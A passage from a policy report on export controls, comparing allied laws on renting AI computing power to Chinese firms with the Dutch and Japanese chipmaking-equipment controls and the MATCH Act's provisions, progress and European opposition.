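The most specific estimate of what Chinese developers would lose concerns Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas access to Nvidia chips. This is one company's estimate and assumes a complete loss, whereas section 744.24 still allows smaller rentals and licensed ones. Not every Chinese developer has depended on foreign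 data centers. DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on Nvidia chips acquired before US controls covered them, as Allen and Goldston recount. But stockpiled chips become outdated, and the demand for rented Blackwells suggests that many developers now want more than they can get in China.

### What allied law covers

Allied governments have mostly treated cloud computing as a way for controlled technology to leak. British and Japanese guidance addresses whether a company exports such technology when it stores files on a foreign server or lets a colleague abroad open them. Japan's trade ministry, METI, generally does not require a licence when a company stores its own files abroad for its own use, but it may require one when the company intends to let someone else obtain them. The guidance is of little help when a customer brings its own files and wants only processing time.

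**European Union.** The definition of an export in Regulation 2021/821 includes sending listed software or technology electronically outside the EU and making it available to people there. A Munich company that gives an engineer in Shanghai access to controlled chip designs needs a licence, even if the engineer never downloads them. Renting out a chip's computing power does not count as an export, because it does not give the customer access to information about the chip.

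The regulation's rules on technical assistance come closer to covering cloud access. They cover repairs, testing, maintenance and "any other technical service", and a lawyer could argue that running someone's training job is a technical service. But a licence is needed only if the assistance relates to a listed item and may serve one of the weapons or military uses in Article 4. The assistance must also go to another country or to a visitor from one, so the rules would not cover assistance to a Hangzhou company's subsidiary in Frankfurt.

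**Britain.** The Export Control Act 2002 defines technical assistance more widely, to include services capable of being used in connection with the development, production or use of any goods or technology. The Act also treats software as technology, so computing power that a customer uses to develop an AI model arguably fits. British ministers currently use their power over technical assistance mainly for weapons. They would need a new order to go further, but might not need a new act, which would put Britain ahead of most other allies.

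**Japan.** Article 25 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers technology, and a separate provision in it lets ministers require permission for services supplied to non-residents. Japan has used this power to stop some professional services to Russia. The power is meant for cases such as carrying out a treaty, joining an international effort for peace, or acting on a cabinet decision about Japan's own security. If several allies agreed on a common control, Japan could more easily describe its own control as part of an international effort. It could then restrict the Hangzhou company's direct rental in Osaka, but not a rental by the company's Japanese subsidiary, which is legally a resident.

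South Korea's Foreign Trade Act covers transfers of strategic technology to foreigners, even inside South Korea. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers technology that someone in Singapore makes available electronically to people abroad. Both provisions apply only to transfers of technology, so an ordinary rental of computing power appears to fall outside them.

| Government | Hangzhou company renting from China | Its local subsidiary |
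|---|---|---|
| EU | Weapons and some military uses | No |
| Britain | Weapons uses now, perhaps more with a new order | Doubtful |
| Japan | Weapons uses now, more if ministers invoke the services power | No |
| South Korea | Only if controlled technology changes hands | No |
| Singapore | Only if controlled technology changes hands | No |

Sanctions provide the best evidence that an ally can regulate cloud access to AI chips. In October 2025, the EU's 19th package of sanctions on Russia banned European companies from supplying AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. European data centers therefore already have to refuse some customers because of where those customers are established. The ban shows that the EU can define a computing service well enough to prohibit it, but it followed three and a half years of full-scale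 war in Ukraine and does not restrict customers based on where they are headquartered.

### Ways to write a matching control

The most complete option would be to require a license before a data center rents more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese-headquartered company. Most allies would need new primary legislation to cover both services and customers inside the country. Under section 744.24, BIS adds up computing power only at one data center or at linked ones, so a customer could apparently rent 300 B200s from each of three unrelated operators without exceeding the threshold at any of them. If an ally required operators to report their contracts, its licensing office could count all three together.

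Monitoring would rely mostly on operators' records. These show which chips an account used and for how long, and inspectors could compare them with electricity bills and invoices. They would not show what the customer was computing, because many large customers rent whole servers and install their own software, and Nvidia's newer chips can encrypt data while they process it. If a licence depended on the type of model, or copied the US exclusion for recommender systems, regulators would have to rely largely on what the customer told them.

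**Conditions on data center permits.** Some governments already choose who may build data centers, and they could restrict whom those data centers serve. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 and has since awarded capacity through competitive calls, so it could write limits on customers into the terms. Malaysia approves projects individually and could do the same. Such conditions may need little or no legislation, and governments could punish violations by withdrawing tax benefits or a grid connection. This approach would work badly in Germany, where local authorities decide on building permits and land-use law gives them no reason to ask about a tenant's Chinese customers. Existing sites would keep their old terms unless the government reopened them.

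**Customer-identity checks.** Banks have to find out who ultimately owns their corporate customers, and a legislature could give cloud companies the same duty. Every ally considered here would probably need a new law or an amendment to an existing one. A regulator would inspect operators' files, as financial regulators do with banks, and fine operators whose files were poor. In the Malaysian rental, an operator that checked only the directors' passports would have found three Malaysians. It would have had to trace the offshore parent to learn who ultimately owned the customer. Resellers would also have to pass ownership information along.

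Identity checks make every other option workable and would help an ally's operators comply with section 744.24, but they do not stop a rental by themselves.

**Reporting above a compute threshold.** An ally unwilling to refuse Chinese customers could start by requiring operators to report large ones. The main design question is whether the threshold should measure computing speed, as the US threshold does, or total use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and it places the resulting duties on the model's developer, not the data center. A customer with 333 B200s, just under the US threshold, would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. Small but long rentals could therefore matter, and reports of chip-hours would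 reveal them.

Power use can help officials decide where to look. In 2025 BIS advised exporters to take extra care with data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. That level is high for this purpose. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run roughly 5,600 chips, nearly 17 times the threshold in section 744.24. Crossing that threshold takes only 42 servers, which draw about 600 kilowatts. The EU already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, so it has a list of almost every site that could serve a customer using that many servers.

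Under sanctions law, the EU could extend its Russian ban to named Chinese companies, or in theory to all of them, without writing a new kind of law, but all 27 member governments would have to consent. Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers act alone, while Singapore mostly limits itself to UN sanctions. Monitoring would be cheap because companies already screen their customers against sanctions lists. But sanctions are a hostile act, and they work best against a named company with a known record. They work less well against a start-up, which can open a new subsidiary faster than EU governments can agree to list it.

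Identity checks combined with reporting are probably the most realistic first step. They would be far weaker than section 744.24, because operators could keep serving Chinese customers of any size. But they require no finding that a chatbot company is a military threat, and governments would learn how large the business is before deciding whether to restrict it.

### Privacy, trade and commercial objections

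Identity checks collect personal data about directors and owners, which can raise privacy objections in European courts. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down a rule that had opened registers of companies' ultimate owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with private life. Banks and authorities can still consult the registers, so a legislature could probably give cloud companies access for a defined purpose. Inspecting what customers run would be much harder to defend, because the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor the information they store. A control based on ownership and chip counts would largely avoid this problem.

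The trade-law objection is that a headquarters test discriminates. Many WTO members, including the EU and Japan, have promised foreign companies open access to their markets for computer services. These promises protect suppliers more than customers, so China would have a weak case over a Hangzhou company that could not rent chips. It would have a better one over a Chinese-owned company in Osaka that needed the chips to sell its own service there and competed with Japanese rivals that could rent them.

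The ally would answer that WTO rules allow measures to protect essential security interests. The security exception for services covers a short list of situations, such as supplying a military establishment or an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel interpreting the equivalent exception for goods held that governments do not have complete freedom to decide when it applies. A control on commercial chatbots would be harder to defend than one on military laboratories. The United States can block a ruling by appealing to a WTO appeals body that no longer functions. The risk is greater for the EU, Japan, Singapore and Britain because they have joined an alternative appeals arrangement, as has China.

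Operators object mainly to losing customers. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) already predicted more compliance work for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. If only some countries restrict rentals, the business may move elsewhere, perhaps to American data centers that section 744.24 does not cover. The usual reply is that advanced chips are scarce, so someone else will rent them. That may be true of a well-connected site in Osaka, but it is less convincing for an operator in Johor that borrowed to build for one large Chinese tenant. An ally could soften the loss by letting existing contracts run until they expire. Congress could remove the unfairness to foreign operators by passing the Remote Access Security Act, if BIS then applied it to data centers in the United States.

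## Chipmaking equipment controls in Japan and the Netherlands, and the MATCH Act

No ally has yet adopted its own version of the headquarters test or of section 744.24. The best evidence of how allies respond to American requests for export controls comes from chipmaking equipment, which Japan and the Netherlands began to control in 2023 at Washington's urging. Within a year, both governments matched the American rules on the most advanced machines, but they did not copy those on customers, servicing and parts. Congress is now close to passing the MATCH Act, which would apply such rules to Japanese and Dutch companies anyway.

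### From the American rule to the Dutch and Japanese ones

A chip factory uses hundreds of machines to deposit thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, etch patterns into those layers and inspect the result. The most expensive are lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer-wavelength light. The best of these are immersion machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The Japanese company Nikon also makes immersion machines.

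No American company competes in advanced lithography. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in most other chipmaking steps, where Japan's Tokyo Electron is one of their main rivals.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It also barred Americans anywhere in the world from helping those factories without a licence. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch engineers could continue. Tokyo Electron could still sell machines that Lam could not. ASML had never sold an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government had withheld the licence since 2019.

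According to press reports, US, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would not discuss the terms, so each government's later actions are the only good evidence of what they agreed.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023, ranging from cleaning and deposition machines to lithography and inspection equipment. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but licensing is easier for 42 countries and regions, which do not include China. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and covers fewer types of machine, mainly newer immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, had told parliament in March that one aim was to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons.

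Japan brought its rule into force 177 days after the January understanding, and the Netherlands did so after 217 days. Both countries already had the legal powers they needed.

The next round concerned older immersion machines. The 2023 Dutch rule applied to machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay error is how far a machine misaligns each layer of a chip with the one below. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories and had any American content. It made an exception for machines on the exporting country's own control list.

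In September 2024 the Netherlands added the two ASML models concerned, the 1970i and the 1980i, to its export control list. From then on, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export them. The Dutch government gained authority over these licensing decisions by adopting the control itself, much as South Korea had done with the Russia rules in 2022.

Both governments have since added other equipment to their controls. In September 2024, Japan listed certain electron microscopes used to examine chips, and in April 2025, the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection machines. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more equipment in December 2024, it excluded shipments from both countries.

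### How closely the three sets of rules match

| Item | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Licence required | Licence required, and none granted for China | Controls some related equipment, but makes no EUV lithography machines |
| Newer immersion machines | Licence required | Licence required since September 2023 | Licence required since July 2023 |
| Older immersion machines | Licence required for advanced Chinese factories | Licence required since September 2024 | No clear equivalent |
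| Etching and deposition | Broad controls | A few types of deposition machine | 14 of the 23 types listed in 2023 |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence to help advanced factories | Licence only for listed parts, software or technology | Similar to the Netherlands |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence required for many unlisted parts | Mostly listed components only | Mostly listed components only |
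| Named Chinese chip companies | Entity List | No equivalent list | List based on weapons concerns |

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands agree most closely on controls for the newest machines, which they can define with a few technical measurements. They differ more on controls that depend on who the customer is and what it does.

A factory can use an older immersion lithography machine to print finer patterns than it was designed for by exposing the same layer several times. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC almost certainly did this to make the 7-nanometre processor that appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. The method is slow and wastes more chips, but it makes older machines valuable to a country that cannot buy EUV. Both BIS and the Dutch government have allowed sales of older machines to Chinese factories that make simpler chips, but a factory can change what it makes after the machine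 arrives.

Lithography machines need frequent repairs, spare parts and software updates, often from the manufacturer's engineers. An American engineer needs a licence to repair a machine in one of SMIC's advanced factories, but a Dutch engineer might not need one if neither the machine nor the parts are on the Dutch control list. Dutch officials can still limit servicing by refusing licences for listed parts and software, but they have less control over the engineer's labour.

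Chinese toolmakers such as Naura buy pumps, valves, lasers and power supplies abroad. The United States restricts sales of parts known to be going into Chinese chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands mostly control specified components, so a Japanese company can generally sell an ordinary valve to Naura without a licence. This may be the most important difference in the long run, because Chinese toolmakers could build replacements for the foreign machines that all three governments restrict.

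SMIC has been on the US Entity List since December 2020, so an American company needs a licence to sell it almost anything subject to US rules. Dutch companies need a licence to sell to SMIC only if the goods are listed.

### Sales to China

Equipment makers' annual reports show a more complicated pattern than backfilling, in which Dutch and Japanese companies would have gained the Chinese sales that American companies lost. The table gives China's share of each company's sales, in percent, by fiscal year. Fiscal years end between March and December, and ASML's figures cover machines but not servicing.

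| Company | Home country | Low point, 2022 or 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 14 | 41 | 33 |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 24 | 44 | 41 |
| Applied Materials | United States | 27 | 37 | 30 |
| Lam Research | United States | 26 | 42 | 34 |
| KLA | United States | 27 | 43 | 33 |

All five companies became more dependent on China after the controls began. ASML's machine sales there rose from about €2.2 billion in 2022 to about €8.9 billion in 2024. Applied Materials' Chinese sales rose from about $7.2 billion in fiscal 2023 to $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP put the five companies' combined Chinese sales in 2024 at $38 billion, 66 percent more than in 2022.

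The largest increase, ASML's, is poor evidence of backfilling because ASML has no American rival in lithography, so its sales could not have directly replaced American ones. Tokyo Electron is a better test because it competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. Its sales in China grew by roughly half in the year to March 2024, from about ¥530 billion to about ¥810 billion. But Lam's sales there grew by about 40 percent in its 2024 fiscal year, so Tokyo Electron did not grow mainly by taking sales from Lam.

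Chinese companies were also building many factories for simpler chips, which the controls mostly did not cover, and they had reason to buy machines before the rules tightened. ASML had a long backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill in 2023 because customers elsewhere had delayed theirs. Some of the later fall in China's share probably reflects strong demand for AI chips elsewhere and the end of this stockpiling.

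National totals cannot show whether a particular Chinese factory replaced a Lam machine with one from Tokyo Electron. That requires sales records by customer and type of machine, which companies do not usually publish. The Select Committee, which obtained information from the companies, reported that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers sell some equipment to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. So some backfilling has occurred, but the public figures do not show how much of the $38 billion it accounts for.

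They also do not capture replacement by Chinese suppliers. Naura's revenue doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan. Tighter Dutch and Japanese controls might reduce backfilling by allies while increasing Naura's sales.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act as H.R. 8170 on 2 April 2026, with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gives the main roles to the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, in coordination with the Energy and Defense Departments. It sets out this sequence:

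1. Within 60 days, the officials list the equipment and factories that the act covers.
2. They begin talks immediately with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern.
3. Within 90 days, they brief two congressional committees on the talks, on possible incentives and on which countries have not adopted the controls.
4. Within 150 days, they either certify that all allied supplier countries have matched the controls or give Congress a list of those that have not.
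5. If they cannot certify this, they extend US controls to equipment from the countries on the list.
6. If a country on the list later adopts the controls, they may lift the US ones for its exports. They must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country has materially weakened its own.

The act would expire after five years.

For chipmaking equipment only, the bill adds much of what ECRA's general duty to seek allied cooperation lacks: named officials, a deadline, an account of the talks and a consequence if they fail. It does not make American controls wait for the allies, since new US rules on American equipment are also due within 150 days. It keeps ECRA's limits on court review, so the resulting rules would be as hard for ASML to challenge as the chip rules are for Nvidia.

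#### Covered equipment and factories

The April bill covers equipment and components that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It names all immersion lithography machines, regardless of overlay, and certain etching and deposition machines. The officials could add other equipment that meets the bill's general standard, including ASML's simpler "dry" DUV machines.

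Allies would have to adopt "countrywide" controls on this equipment instead of judging each sale by what the Chinese factory makes. A Dutch ministry that now approves an older immersion machine for a factory making car chips would have to refuse it. The bill exempts existing factories in China that remain owned and operated by companies headquartered outside the countries of concern.

A second set of controls covers servicing at particular factories and almost anything a toolmaker might send to them. These include factories that make advanced chips in China and plants connected to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker. The definition also covers companies that have a joint research agreement with one of these firms. Read literally, it has no geographical limit for these companies, so it could cover a plant in Europe.

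The allies would find this second set much harder to adopt, because they lack a general power to blacklist civilian companies. The bill gives them some flexibility by accepting controls with "the same practical effect". The Dutch government might meet that standard by quietly refusing every relevant licence, but it would first have to require licences for many ordinary parts.

#### Extending US jurisdiction

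If the Netherlands did not match the US controls, ASML would need an American licence to ship an immersion machine from its Dutch factory to Shanghai, and the bill would require officials to refuse it. The bill uses the foreign direct product rule to cover machines made with US technology, and sets the de minimis threshold at zero to cover machines with any controlled US content. It also covers machines containing chips that were presumably designed or made with US technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such chips, so few would fall outside US jurisdiction.

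The bill would also let BIS restrict what foreign toolmakers do with essential American components. ASML gets its light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so BIS could block their use in machines bound for China without claiming broad jurisdiction over the finished machine. This is probably the most effective threat, because BIS can enforce an order to an American factory more easily than one to a Dutch factory.

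The officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, with the agreement of the Defense and Energy Secretaries. They would have to certify that the delay served national security and that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. Negotiating in good faith would not be enough.

### How the bill changed

Baumgartner offered a revised version in the House Foreign Affairs Committee later in April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) kept the basic sequence but gave allies more time and officials more discretion.

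| Provision | Bill as introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for diplomacy | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications for covered equipment | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing covered equipment and factories | Licence required, applications denied | Licence required |
| Report to Congress on talks | Briefing after 90 days | Written report after 120 days |
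| Chinese companies | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, toolmakers and their partners | Certain SMIC, CXMT and YMTC facilities, and toolmakers |

Under the substitute, Huawei and Hua Hong factories would no longer count because of the companies' names alone, but they would still count if they made advanced chips in China. The substitute also dropped the list of partners. It still covered older immersion machines by citing an existing control-list entry while disregarding one of that entry's performance limits, apparently the one on overlay.

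The substitute is stricter in other respects. BIS would have to write to the heads of foreign toolmakers, setting out the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. It could also reimpose US controls if an ally weakened its own controls through its "licensing administration policies or practices", not just by changing its law. American officials would therefore judge how Dutch and Japanese officials decide individual cases.

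The substitute also protects American toolmakers. It would not direct officials to impose unilateral controls if an ally's controls would be weaker in practice, and an extension could not harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied competitors. These provisions suggest that the sponsors cared about Lam and Applied Materials losing sales to Tokyo Electron as well as about what China could buy.

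Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate companion, S. 4281, the same month. According to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would cover older machines and their servicing, and allies would be expected to match American controls.

#### The defense bill

House and Senate negotiators then put a version of the MATCH Act into the annual defense bill. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That morning, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had still reported a possible delay.

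A South Korean newspaper article, 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), describes the main terms. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue rules, as in the original bill, rather than the longer period in the substitute. The named equipment includes advanced bonding machines, which join chips together in memory stacks and other products, and ASML's immersion machines. If allies do not adopt similar controls, US controls would extend to equipment from their countries.

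The defense bill keeps the exemption for existing foreign-owned factories in China. This matters most to South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and could otherwise lose access to new machines. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised how BIS's November rule came about, told Reuters that the equipment provisions were weaker than in the original bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the defense bill would still press allies to stop maintaining machines in Chinese chip factories.

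The bill is not yet law. According to Techkoll, the House Rules Committee was due to consider it on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The President would then have to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal points out, so the MATCH Act has a much better chance in this package than on its own.

If the President signed it on 20 December, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands each took more than 150 days to change their rules after reaching the understanding. To meet the new deadline, they would have to both negotiate and change their rules in that time.

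### The sponsors' case

The sponsors begin their argument with the military importance of AI, writing in the April bill's opening section that advanced computing is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". The United States and its allies still lead in the machines needed to make advanced chips, and the sponsors consider controls on those machines among the best ways to protect that lead.

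The bill's sponsors also say that adversaries are "exploiting gaps in the current export control regime". The bill names 15 Chinese companies, ten of them in the equipment business. The sponsors regard Chinese toolmakers as central to China's efforts to overcome the controls and want to deny them both American and allied components. They also want allies to adopt the same rules to ensure "a level global playing field".

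The case for the MATCH Act is strongest on servicing and components. Machines that China bought lawfully will keep making advanced chips for years if foreign engineers maintain them, and a ban on new sales does not prevent this. Public sales data also fit the sponsors' concern that China has bought a great deal of equipment while governments negotiated. The Select Committee's findings support the complaint about unequal rules, though rising American sales make it harder to argue that the controls have simply given the Chinese market to foreign competitors.

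The act could also speed the growth of Chinese toolmakers. A factory that can no longer buy ASML or Tokyo Electron machines has a strong reason to help local suppliers improve theirs. The sponsors' answer is the ban on components, which would slow those suppliers too. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly China can make the components itself, and there is little public evidence on that.

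According to 부산일보, support for the bill grew in December after members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that the company's chips had reached China through other countries. The Netherlands therefore faces new restrictions partly because of anger about smuggled American chips, which has little to do with Dutch machines.

### The Dutch and European case

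The Dutch government objects mainly to losing the power to decide on export restrictions itself. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

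That warning fits the April bill fairly well. The bill's general definition could cover most lithography machines, and its countrywide controls would also block servicing outside the exempted foreign-owned factories. If McGuire is right that negotiators softened the bill, the warning may overstate the effect of the negotiated text. But ASML would still lose sales of immersion machines, and probably some of the income from maintaining those it has already sold.

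ASML can survive tighter controls, though they would be costly. China Money Network puts its 2025 sales at €32.7 billion, including 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines. The DUV total includes dry machines and sales outside China, so only some of those sales are at stake. In January 2026, ASML forecast that China's share of its sales would fall to about a fifth that year, with or without a new law.

Dutch politicians have opposed the bill since at least June, when NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported Dutch ministers' second visit to Washington in a short period. In November the cabinet rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Kabinet wijst Amerikaanse MATCH Act over ASML-export af*, 2026). The Dutch lower house then urged Congress not to pass the bill "in this form" (Nieuws.nl, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres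 op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*, 2026). It later sent members of Congress a letter, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) called an unusually direct step for one parliament to take with another.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, and offered to look for "a common solution". On 9 December Sjoerdsma left for Washington again. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) described the trip as a final attempt to stop the legislation.

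Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO. Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with important components. Zeiss warned of disruption to chip supply chains. Since the April bill also covers components, Germany would probably count as an allied supplier country itself.

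The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after the meeting that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He argued that Europe's controls were effective, with no leakage, and offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing".

Šefčovič and the bill's sponsors seem to be talking about different problems. There is little public evidence of leakage, if that means machines reaching China without a required Dutch licence. But the sponsors mainly object to sales and repairs that Dutch law allows, so better Dutch enforcement would not satisfy them.

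The EU does not appear to have announced any countermeasure. One of two laws it could use is its blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with foreign laws listed in an annex, such as certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the annex, ASML could face penalties in Europe for obeying the act and in the United States for ignoring it. ASML relies so much on American customers and components that it would be a poor company on which to test the statute.

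The other law is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. It lets the EU impose tariffs or limit market access when another country uses trade measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act nearly fits that description, because it would restrict Dutch exports unless the Dutch government changed its rules. A qualified majority of member states would have to agree that coercion had occurred, and the procedure starts with attempts to negotiate. The EU's only visible plan for now is Šefčovič's offer of talks.

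### What carries over to AI chips and cloud access

The equipment controls suggest that allies would find it easiest to match the AI chip controls by adding a performance threshold to their own lists. Japan and the Netherlands accepted such thresholds for equipment fairly quickly when the rules applied to all destinations and did not mention China, and they could do the same with total processing performance. But the headquarters test and section 744.24 depend on who the customer is. After more than three years of talks, Japan and the Netherlands have not matched the American equipment rules that work this way.

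BIS's treatment of older immersion machines is a useful model for an exemption. BIS claimed authority over a machine but gave it up once the exporting country added that machine to its own control list. American officials did not have to judge the whole Dutch export control system, so the Netherlands knew exactly what it had to do. An exemption from section 744.24 would be harder to write because no list entry describes a cloud customer.

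Equipment is also much easier to monitor than chips or cloud access. A handful of companies make the most important machines, and an immersion lithography machine is too large to hide in a shipment of ordinary servers. It also needs regular maintenance, so the maker usually knows where it is and can withdraw support if the customer breaks the rules. AI chips pass through many resellers and need far less help from Nvidia once they are running. To control cloud access, an allied government would have to supervise every large data center in the country rather than one or two equipment makers.

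The MATCH Act does not require allies to control AI chips or cloud services. Separate provisions of the defense bill cover those, according to 부산일보. They include the AI Overwatch Act's ban on chip sales and a provision that would require companies from China and other countries of concern to get a Commerce licence to remotely use advanced chips abroad above a certain scale. If the licensing provision passes, BIS will have clearer support from Congress for regulating remote access than it had when it issued section 744.24.

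Congress could later apply the MATCH Act's approach to cloud access by giving allies a deadline and accepting any control with the same practical effect. That standard would suit allies that cannot discriminate openly against Chinese-owned companies, because they could require permits for large computing contracts instead. But 150 days would be very little time, because most allies would need a new law to control the rental of computing power. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands only had to add machines to lists under existing laws.

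## What governments weigh when they decide whether to match

A government with the legal power to match section 744.24 could still decide not to. Matching would mean giving up customers and risking Chinese retaliation to support a rule that BIS already enforces by controlling the supply of chips. BIS's need for that help depends on who makes the chips and what happens to them after delivery.

### Who makes AI chips

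American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips sold outside China, but Taiwan and South Korea do most of the manufacturing, including production of the high-bandwidth memory packaged with each processor. The figures below are 2025 estimates from Epoch AI, TrendForce and Counterpoint Research.

| Stage | Main companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD (all US) | Nvidia: over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power |
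| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips, and about 70 percent of all contract chipmaking revenue |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (US) | TSMC: most of it |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 57, 22 and 21 percent of revenue |

TSMC has begun making some Nvidia chips in Arizona. But Micron makes much of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan, so the American share of production is smaller than it appears in the table.

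### Whether the United States needs allies

One could argue from these figures that allied laws are unnecessary, because the United States can restrict chips without new legislation in South Korea or Japan. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung all use American tools, so the foreign direct product rule covers nearly every advanced chip and the memory attached to it. Nvidia will not knowingly ship a chip that BIS has forbidden it to ship, and a foreign operator that breaks the rules may get no more chips.

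The argument is mostly right for the first sale of a chip. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, disagrees because allied countries make the memory and the chipmaking equipment, but the United States already claims jurisdiction over much of both. Park more persuasively argues that the controls cost some allied economies far more than others, and that Washington will find it hard to keep their cooperation unless it offsets some of those costs.

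US jurisdiction is much less useful after delivery. Suppose BIS suspects that the operator near Osaka is letting the Hangzhou company use 400 of its B200s without a licence. BIS can get sales records from Nvidia, question the operator and, if Japan agrees, send an official to look at the site. If the operator refuses to cooperate, BIS can put it on the Entity List. Only the Japanese authorities can:

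- enter the building and seize servers or billing records without the owner's consent;
- compel local staff and resellers to hand over documents;
- arrest and prosecute people in Japan.

To do any of this, the police generally need to suspect an offence under Japanese law, and Japan has no law against the rental. The United States could ask for help under a legal assistance treaty, but such treaties often let a government refuse a search when the conduct is not a crime under its own law. A matching Japanese law would be useful even if it covered the same rentals as section 744.24, because it would give the police legal grounds to investigate.

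The Entity List is a serious threat to a data center operator but little threat to a reseller that exists for a single shipment and whose owners can register a new company next month.

Better technology could replace some inspections. The proposed Chip Security Act would require export-controlled AI chips to include a way of verifying their location, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025). Location verification would help BIS find smuggled chips, but it would not help with the rental in Osaka, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

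### A worked example

Suppose an ally is deciding whether to pass a law matching section 744.24, and cares only about expected gains and losses. The figures below are invented, and the last column is in millions of dollars a year.

| Term | Assumption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales if it matches | Chinese customers rent $1,000 million of computing power, and operators find new customers for 80 percent of it | 200 |
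| Chinese retaliation if it matches | A 30 percent chance of losing $2,000 million | 600 |
| Security benefit if it matches | What the government would pay for the reduced risk | 200 |
| US penalties if it refuses | A 20 percent chance of losing $1,500 million | 300 |

Matching has a net cost of 200 + 600 − 200 = 600, while refusing costs 300. The government refuses.

The next table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the government would match.

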